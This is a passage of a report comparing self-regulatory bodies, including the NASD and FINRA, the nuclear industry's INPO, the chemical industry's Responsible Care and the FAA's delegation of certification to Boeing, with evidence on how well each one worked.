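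Expulsion worked well against brokers who cheated one another, because the victim was another member who would certainly complain. Investors outside the exchange had much less protection. In the 1920s, groups of traders formed stock pools, which bought a company's shares, pushed up the price with sham trades and false reports, and then sold to the public. Joseph Kennedy, whom Roosevelt later appointed the first chairman of the SEC, made more than $60,000 in four months from a pool in the shares of the glass maker Libby-Owens-Ford. Brokers earned commissions on the extra trading no matter who lost money, so they had little reason to stop the pools. Like the railways' rate agreements, the exchange's minimum commissions raised what customers paid, and the exchange kept them until 1975. State regulators had little authority over a national exchange.

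The Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by 89 percent between September 1929 and July 1932. It is hard to know how much the pools contributed. Brokers' loans had also grown from $1.5 billion in 1922 to $8.5 billion in 1929, and investors who buy with borrowed money often have to sell when prices fall. The exchange was slow to admit any failure. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* quotes the exchange's president, who in 1930 called it "a triumphant example of the possibilities of self-regulation in modern business".

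### The compromise of 1934 and 1938

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required exchanges to register with it and obey its orders, but the exchanges still policed their own members. John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce, argued that exchanges might be less diligent than the government wished, but that direct public regulation would be ineffective on such a large scale. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door" that he hoped never to use.

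Many dealers traded "over the counter", directly with one another and with customers instead of on an exchange. Their trade association, founded in 1912, had no power to enforce its standards, and many members preferred this. A New Deal law of 1933 let industries write codes with legal force, and the investment bankers wrote one. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law in 1935, but officials still asked the SEC to enforce the bankers' code. The SEC instead favoured an independent self-regulatory body and worked with the industry on a new law.

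The result was the Maloney Act of 1938, which allowed a brokers' association to register with the SEC if its rules gave members fair representation, prevented fraud and unreasonable commissions, provided for discipline and protected investors (Peirce 2015, *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. The act's framers had expected several associations, perhaps one for each region, but according to the SEC Historical Society the NASD had no counterpart for 36 years.

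Congress strengthened both the NASD and its supervisor, the SEC. From 1975, the NASD and the exchanges needed the SEC's approval to change their rules, and the SEC could rewrite those rules itself. In 1983 Congress made membership of a self-regulatory organisation compulsory for nearly all brokers.

Before 1983, a firm could stay out of the NASD, and the SEC regulated such firms directly under a 1964 law. About 600 firms were in this programme when Congress abolished it. The SEC had concluded that direct regulation used its resources inefficiently, and that fixing the programme's weak rule-making and data collection would cost more. The programme provides the closest American comparison between private and public regulation of brokers. But the SEC mainly considered cost, and its reasons do not show whether customers of the 600 firms lost more to fraud than customers of NASD members.

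### The missing odd eighths

In 1971 the NASD created Nasdaq, an electronic market that it owned while also policing the dealers who used it. Each dealer, or market maker, quoted one price for buying a share and a higher price for selling it, both in eighths of a dollar. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, was a cost to investors and income for dealers.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, although dealers in similar shares on the New York Stock Exchange regularly did.

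Without odd eighths, the narrowest possible spread doubles from 12.5 cents to 25 cents. If the dealers' best buying price is $20 and their best selling price is $20¼, an investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250. If one dealer offered to sell at $20⅛, the loss would be $125. Competition should have produced such offers, since they would attract customers. Christie and Schultz could not explain their absence by trading volume or other ordinary influences on spreads, and asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

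After newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994, dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco suddenly began using odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half, according to a study by Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris. The dealers' costs can't have halved overnight, so the old spreads must have been wider than they would have been under competition. The earlier pattern alone didn't show this, because it might have been a harmless habit of rounding.

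Nasdaq dealers could easily identify anyone who broke their pricing convention because each dealer's quotes appeared on every rival's screen, whereas a railway could hide its rebates from the rest of its pool. In 1996 the SEC reported that dealers had coordinated prices and harassed those who did not conform. The dealers had also shared information about customers' orders, selectively refused to honour their quotes and reported trades late.

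The SEC censured the NASD for failing to enforce its own rules, and found that the dealers' "undue influence" over the association had made the consequences of that failure worse. It required the NASD to give public members a larger role on its board, make its staff more independent and have professional staff chair disciplinary hearings. Nasdaq's members voted in 2000 to separate the market from the association.

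The affair is clear evidence of capture, because the dealers influenced the body that should have stopped them. It also counts against the SEC, the NASD's supervisor, which had been able to rewrite the association's rules since 1975 but did not censure it until two years after academics published the evidence.

### FINRA's money and powers

By the early 2000s, about 180 firms belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange. The two sometimes had conflicting rules and examined the same conduct twice. In 2007 the NASD merged with the exchange's enforcement arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. The Trump administration is considering FINRA as a model for frontier AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

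| Task | FINRA | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Writes them | Approves them and can change or delete them |
| Inspection | Examines firms and monitors trading | Examines FINRA and can also act against firms |
| Discipline | Brings cases and decides them first | Hears appeals and can confirm, change or cancel a penalty |
| Fees | Sets them | Publishes proposed changes for comment |

FINRA had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). About 60 percent came from regulatory fees on members, 23 percent from charges for services such as exams and registration, and 17 percent from contract work, including work for other regulators. It receives no federal funding. Its board includes representatives of firms and of the public. The board sent or approved $150 million in rebates to members that year because trading and industry revenues had been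 unexpectedly high.

A regulator that keeps its fines might be tempted to impose too many. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $74.2 million in fines, less than 5 percent of its operating revenue. FINRA does not count on fines in its budget, and its board can spend them only on certain purposes, such as technology, training and investor education. This weakens the temptation but does not remove it, because without the fines FINRA would have to pay for these projects from its reserves or other income.

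In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. It expelled one firm, barred 187 people from the industry (about 3 for every 10,000 registered), suspended 235 people and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement.

FINRA's enforcement totals are a poor measure of its success. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, while fines, restitution and other repayments rose from $87 million to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Fewer cases could mean that brokers behaved better or that FINRA caught less misconduct, and a few large cases can account for most of a year's penalties.

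### Advisers with records of misconduct

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) offers better evidence on how brokers behave. It uses FINRA's public records on about 1.2 million people who worked as advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was over 15 percent. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

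About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff. Misconduct was also more common in counties with more elderly people and less education, which suggests that some firms relied on customers who did not check an adviser's history.

Anyone can look up these records for free on FINRA's BrokerCheck website. Publishing them evidently does not keep repeat offenders out of the industry when some employers tolerate a bad record and many customers never check. FINRA can bar an adviser, but most of these advisers kept working.

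The study cannot show whether a purely public regulator would do better, because every adviser in the sample worked under the same mixture of private and public oversight. The records also include complaints that firms settled without a finding of guilt, and leave out misconduct that nobody detected. A stricter regulator might appear worse because it would record more cases.

Bernard Madoff's fraud shows that public regulators can miss serious misconduct too. The SEC had enough information in 1992 to justify an extensive investigation, according to its inspector general. But neither the SEC nor FINRA acted on the fraud until Madoff confessed in 2008, after cheating investors out of billions of dollars.

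### Capture, accountability and state control

The changes after 1996 made the association more independent of the dealers, but Peirce, now an SEC commissioner, argues that they left it accountable to nobody. On this view, FINRA no longer answers to its members, as a true self-regulator would, and it does not answer to the public, as a government agency does. Its monopoly makes this worse, because a firm that dislikes FINRA has no other association to join.

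FINRA replies that the SEC examines its budget, governance, pay and regulatory work, that Congress oversees it, and that the Government Accountability Office audits the SEC's supervision. These controls exist, but getting a decision can take years. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing*, written by lawyers for the broker Frank Black, reports that the SEC took 11 years to reduce Black's penalty and lift a lifetime ban. In another case, the SEC cancelled $1.6 million in fines, a result the defendants' law firm called "extremely rare" in The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*. Rare reversals might mean that FINRA usually decides correctly or that the SEC defers to it too readily.

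Courts can also review the SEC's decisions as supervisor. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC's denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026) describes a company that asked the SEC in 2021 to cancel or change three FINRA rules on arbitration. The SEC refused, and in July 2026 the court told it to reconsider because it had not adequately explained its refusal. The company still had no final answer five years after its request.

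Other critics think the government has too much control. The Cato Institute calls the growth of the SEC's powers since 1934 the "federalization" of self-regulation, and writes that the SEC has moved from keeping a shotgun behind the door to "standing in the room". It accepts that gaps in private enforcement justified some of this growth. But each new approval or appeal slows the private body, and speed was one of the main reasons for having one.

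The evidence that member firms captured their regulator is strongest for the NASD of the early 1990s. Since then, there has been stronger evidence of slow review than of member firms controlling FINRA. The worry about state control is partly justified, because FINRA can no longer change a rule without going through the SEC. But FINRA still does most of the daily work of inspection and discipline, and its members pay for it. If FINRA closed, the SEC would have to hire many more staff or carry out far fewer inspections.

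### Expulsion and the Constitution

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give a private body regulatory power over others without government supervision. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices, which a public commission could approve, reject or change. The D.C. Circuit takes the later case to mean that a private body may act only "as an aid" to an agency that makes the final decision.

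FINRA's power to expel firms came under this doctrine because membership is compulsory. A firm expelled from the stock exchange of 1817 could still trade with people outside it, but a firm expelled from FINRA generally cannot trade securities at all, because federal law requires firms to belong to an association and FINRA is the only one available.

In 2019 FINRA brought a case against Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City that had replaced a $100 annual account fee with a $5,000 monthly fee. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that the fees were unreasonable and that Alpine had seized customers' shares. It expelled Alpine, ordered it to pay $2.3 million to customers and told it to stop charging the fees. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold, and later sued, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm,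 alleging that it had defied the order on fees more than 35,000 times.

An expulsion under the faster procedure took effect immediately, before the SEC could review it. Alpine could have asked the SEC for a delay, but it would have had to show a strong likelihood of winning, and the firm might have closed during the weeks or months it could take the SEC to decide. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that expulsion before SEC review probably violated the doctrine, and barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed.

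The ruling did not block FINRA's other penalties, since FINRA can return a fine or lift an order if the SEC later disagrees. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have halted the whole proceeding. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* summarises Walker's objection that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first decisions. The majority replied that FINRA was enforcing only its own rules against Alpine, and that private exchanges had held disciplinary hearings long before Congress regulated them.

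In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. FINRA changed its rules so that expulsions under the faster procedure must wait for SEC review. In the latest ruling, on 23 April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed Alpine's lawsuit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that Howell sided with FINRA on seven of eight counts. She held that FINRA is a private body, so the president does not have to appoint its officers, and that the SEC supervises it closely enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes Alpine's lawyer as saying the firm would return to the D.C. Circuit.

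The original expulsion case has moved slowly. Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions* reports that FINRA's appeal body upheld the expulsion in March 2025 but delayed it until the SEC could review it, and cut the repayment to customers to $802,678. The SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025) shows that the two sides were still filing written arguments in December 2025. Review before expulsion protects a firm from wrongful closure, but it lets a firm that has mistreated customers stay in business for years. The D.C. Circuit thought this risk acceptable because the SEC could bring its own case against Alpine and customers could see the firm's record on BrokerCheck.

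Howell did not decide the eighth count, on whether firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial. That claim belongs in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld FINRA's authority over a firm's owner who had never registered with it. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that the judges also questioned whether such cases can proceed without a jury.

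## Nuclear power and chemicals: two industry bodies founded after disasters

Brokers have to belong to FINRA, but nuclear operators and chemical makers set up their own bodies voluntarily, each after a disaster at one company damaged the whole industry's reputation. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical makers responded with a programme called Responsible Care. INPO sent inspectors into its members' plants, while Responsible Care let companies assess themselves.

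In both industries, managers said they had acted because one company's accident could hurt all the others. INPO's founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) tested this idea on the chemical industry. The study covered 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had killed or injured someone, excluding Bhopal. It measured how the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations moved in the five days after each accident. An accident at one company hurt the others' share prices more after Bhopal than before it.

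A shared reputation gives companies a reason to prevent one another's accidents, but also to hide them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, evidence damaging to both companies began to come out. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, other nuclear companies pressed them to settle, and they did.

### How INPO works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses American nuclear plants and checks that they follow its rules. INPO judges the same plants against its own standards, which are often stricter. It describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to INPO, which now has 22 members. Most of INPO's board members are chief executives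 of these companies. An advisory council of outsiders, such as scientists and educators, has no vote.

INPO staff and experienced employees of other plants visit each plant together. The company receives a written report and a numerical rating. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to members' chief executives, so each knows whose plants are doing worst. INPO argues that plant staff will speak frankly only if nobody outside can use their words against the company, and members are expected to keep its reports out of lawsuits. But people who live near a reactor cannot look up its rating the way an investor can look up a broker's record.

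Members also insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL sells cover only to INPO members and uses INPO's reports in setting premiums, so a poor inspection can cost a company money. Like the boiler insurers, NEIL has its own money at stake when equipment fails. The NRC requires plants to carry insurance against on-site damage, so a company that left INPO would have to find this cover elsewhere.

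If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it first tells the plant's managers. If they do not report the breach, INPO must make sure that the regulator, the NRC, hears of it. The NRC can fine a plant, close it or revoke its licence.

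The NRC saves effort by using operating data that INPO collects. It also relies on INPO's accreditation of training for plant staff. NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, had belonged to INPO for seven years, so peer pressure had not been enough to prevent this.

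INPO blamed the company's senior management. It could not dismiss anyone, but it could influence the NRC, which decided when the plant would reopen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says INPO engineered the removal of a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC. Both of Philadelphia Electric's top executives left in early 1988. The closed plant was earning nothing, and the board had little hope of persuading the NRC to let Peach Bottom restart while the industry's own inspectors were calling the company's managers unfit.

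INPO has seldom taken its findings to the NRC. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) counts two cases, and in one of them the NRC made its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. Frequent disclosure would make plant staff less willing to talk to INPO, so disclosure works better as a threat than as a routine penalty.

The threat is useless when INPO does not notice a problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, still held in the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. Acid deposits had been building up on the lid for years, but neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections had uncovered the corrosion.

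Public oversight failed at Davis-Besse as badly as private oversight did. The NRC had asked plants of this type to check for cracks in the reactor lid by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

Some of the usual measures of good performance may have made the corrosion harder to see. A plant that runs for a long time without stopping scores well on reliability, but workers can examine the lid properly only when the reactor is shut down. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, written after the discovery, lists attitudes to safety among the fundamental problems behind Three Mile Island. The corrosion at Davis-Besse showed that at least one plant still had such problems 23 years after that accident.

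### How much INPO improved the plants

American reactors became far more reliable after 1979. Federal energy statistics show that they produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the typical plant was available to produce over 93 percent of its maximum, and that radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents were near record lows. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years. INPO is also finding it hard to meet its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

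Reliability is only indirect evidence of safety. No American reactor has had an accident like Three Mile Island since, but such accidents would be rare even without INPO. Suppose each reactor had a 1 in 2,000 chance of such an accident each year. A hundred reactors would then have about a 10 percent chance of running for 45 years without one. If the risk were 1 in 5,000, the chance would be about 41 percent. The clean record is fairly good evidence against the higher risk, but it can't show whether the true risk is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 50,000.

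Several other changes could have improved reliability. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators learned from experience as new plants got past their early faults. In the late 1990s many states deregulated their electricity markets, and independent companies began buying reactors and selling the power at market prices. These companies lost revenue whenever a reactor stopped, so they had a strong reason to keep it running. But few plants had been sold before 1999, so the sales can't explain most of the improvement since 1980. The prospect of competition may have had some effect before then.

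Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and found that its work reduced unplanned shutdowns and let plants spend more time at full output. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the plants' own teams deserve most of the credit. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare its members with American plants outside it. They can compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, where many companies never joined Responsible Care.

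### A code without inspectors

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Nash finds that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to take part.

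The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They covered pollution, safety at work, emergency planning and dealings with neighbours, suppliers and customers. The codes set out what companies had to organise, but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

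Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". *Policing Pollution* (1994), a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already warned that members would be tempted to leave the work to others.

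Campaigners tested whether members kept their promise to be open with the public. In 1992 a consumer group telephoned 192 plants in the programme and asked nine questions about their policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated its test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

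### Members' emissions

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that plants must report to the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

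Companies that joined were dirtier than others of their size and type, and their scores then improved more slowly than those of non-members. But the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The study provides no evidence that Responsible Care reduced emissions, and only weak evidence that it made them worse.

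The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990 among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have shifted public attention to non-members.

Companies chose whether to join, which makes it hard to interpret comparisons between members and non-members. Members may have joined because they expected trouble in cutting pollution, and so would have improved slowly with or without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to get around this by using the fact that whole companies join, while pollution differs by plant. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, because it has to do some of the work anyway. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. Any difference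 in the Louisiana plant's emissions associated with that pressure should therefore come from membership.

An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants and found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average. The final analysis, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to almost four years of that decline.

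The method fails if companies move cleaner technology from one plant to another, because pressure in New Jersey would then also affect plants in Louisiana. The size of the estimate also changed a lot with the sample and the method. But neither version of the study, nor the one by King and Lenox, found that membership cut pollution on average.

### Members' accidents

The same two economists found a more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same fourteen years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but members also tended to run more hazardous plants.

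To separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined, they used a law on hazardous air pollutants. Companies that emitted a lot of these had to clean up anyway, so promising to do so under Responsible Care cost them little, and they were more likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the law had no direct effect on accidents, because a device that burns off fumes in a chimney does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from bursting. The table gives their estimates for member plants, taken from their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

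| Accidents a year per 100 member plants | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents linked to the codes or to chemical processes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The first row implies that Responsible Care prevented 69 percent of members' serious accidents, which is probably too high. Accidents linked to the codes or to chemical processes are a subset of serious accidents, so members could not have had 6.70 of them but only 4.31 serious accidents in total. The first two differences are also significant only at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, and the estimated fall in fatal accidents could easily be due to chance.

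Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also matched members with non-members that had similar measured characteristics, and estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Member plants had about 126 serious accidents over the fourteen years. Without the programme, they would have had about 180 by the matching estimate and about 340 by the larger one. Matching can't allow for differences that nobody measured, but its result is easier to believe.

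Responsible Care could have reduced accidents without reducing pollution because companies gain more from preventing accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs. Many safety measures are also cheap, such as getting senior managers to focus on safety and having plants audit themselves. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and plants had to report some chemicals that the law did not restrict, so a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them. Accidents were more like the earlier example of railway couplers, while routine pollution was more like the river, where the harm fell on outsiders.

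### What certification changed

The association approved independent certification in 2002 and required it from 2005. Outside auditors had to certify every member by the end of 2007 and every three years after that. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King praised the industry for this response to the research. He reported early signs that it was working, as members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

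Later studies found no clear improvement in plants' results. They measured how members' records changed after 2005 and subtracted the change among non-members over the same years, which removes trends that affected both groups. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants over the same years and found no clear average effect on emissions.

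Serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. Members may also have made the easy safety improvements before 2005. In their 2014 working paper, Li and colleagues found no significant safety advantage for members between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the early benefit had faded or other companies had caught up.

Emissions are harder to explain this way, because members had not done well on them before. The most likely reason is that the auditors were certifying management practices. An auditor can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing waste and follows it, but can't demand a particular reduction if the code doesn't require one.

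### Why INPO seems to have worked better

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every nuclear operator, now 22 companies | 130 companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, with about a third of chemical plants |
| Inspection | INPO staff and people from other plants | Self-assessment, with reviews by other companies from 1996 |
| Penalties | Pressure from chief executives and boards, suspension, a report to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
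| Insurance | NEIL requires membership and sees the reports | Insurers grew warier of chemical companies in general after Bhopal |
| Public regulator | One agency that can close a plant | Separate agencies for pollution and safety at work |

**Shared reputation.** Both industries feared for their reputations, so that fear cannot explain the difference by itself. It also did not oblige chemical companies to pollute less, because they could also try to reassure the public. Their association spent millions on advertising, and members gave thousands of plant tours. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one company did less damage to the others' share prices, especially if the company at fault was a member. Investors may have reacted less because plants were safer, if accidents really had fallen, but reassurance alone could have had the same effect.

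**Number and similarity of companies.** Suppose careless operation saves a company $5 million a year but adds $66 million to the industry's expected losses, which all companies share equally. In a group of 22 companies, the careless one bears $3 million of the loss and gains $2 million overall, so a penalty of just over $2 million would deter it. In a group of 160, it bears about $0.4 million and gains $4.6 million, so the penalty would have to be more than twice as large. Nuclear operators also ran similar equipment and, until deregulation, mostly did not compete for customers, so they could inspect one another's plants without revealing much to a competitor.

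**Insurance.** Private insurers already covered nuclear plants' liability to the public before Three Mile Island, but this did not prevent the accident. From 1975, federal law also made all operators share the cost of any very large accident. But they had to pay only after an accident, and they did not set up a body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. NEIL probably helped by charging members in advance and using INPO's inspections to set the price. But it began at about the same time as INPO, so nobody can observe what either would have achieved alone.

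King and Lenox credit much of INPO's success to fear of the NRC, which Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The best evidence for this is Peach Bottom, where INPO got its way with the NRC's help. But the NRC had existed since 1975 without producing anything like INPO, and at Davis-Besse it was reluctant to use its power. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chairman of the presidential commission investigating it said that the oil industry might need a body like INPO, but that it would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

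Inspection alone probably does not explain the contrast between INPO and Responsible Care, since Responsible Care gained outside auditors in 2005 without a clear improvement. INPO had few members, similar plants, real inspections, an insurer and a powerful regulator all at once, and Responsible Care had none of these to the same degree, so two cases can't separate their effects.

The comparison also makes INPO look better than it should, because researchers judged the two bodies by different results. Reliable reactors make money for their owners, and Camacho quotes Place's estimate that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Critics of Responsible Care mostly measured pollution, which companies could often release without paying for it. Responsible Care may have done well on serious accidents, where its members also had money at stake, at least in its first decade.

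New reactor companies may soon show how much INPO depends on having a small group of similar members. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many of these companies are start-ups with unfamiliar designs, and they have not seen the savings that established operators credit to INPO. An adviser to one of the start-ups, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because it trusts the industry's own safety culture.

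## Aircraft: certification work delegated to manufacturers

INPO's inspections supplement those of a public regulator, whereas in American aviation, manufacturers' employees do much of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency responsible for air safety, has delegated work this way for more than 50 years. The arrangement came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

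### How delegation works

The FAA issues a type certificate for a new aircraft design once the manufacturer has shown, through tests and analysis, that the design meets federal safety standards. Each aircraft built to that design then needs an airworthiness certificate before an airline can fly it. The FAA is responsible for examining the manufacturer's evidence and deciding whether the design complies, but the law lets it delegate this work to qualified people outside the agency.

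The FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers because an airliner needs far more compliance findings than the agency's staff could make, and because the people who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reasons. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

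The FAA used to choose the individual engineers who acted for it. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme it created in 2005 and fully introduced by 2009, it authorises companies instead, and experienced companies choose the people themselves.

| | Individual designees | Boeing's representatives under ODA |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
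| Who pays them | Their employer or client | Boeing |
| Whom they deal with | A contact at the FAA | Mainly Boeing managers and advisers, who pass information to the FAA |

When the MAX crashed, Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office overseeing them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Like the steamboat inspectors of 1838, the representatives were paid by the business they were checking. The FAA could remove a designee for poor work but rarely did, and one removal took more than three years. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems said that designees once expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but "that check is no longer there."

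The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 and kept only 12. To choose which tasks to keep, the FAA had to know which parts of the design were dangerous, and it depended on Boeing for much of that information.

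### A stronger MCAS

Boeing developed the MAX from an older 737 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up, which could lead to a stall (a loss of lift from the wings). To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

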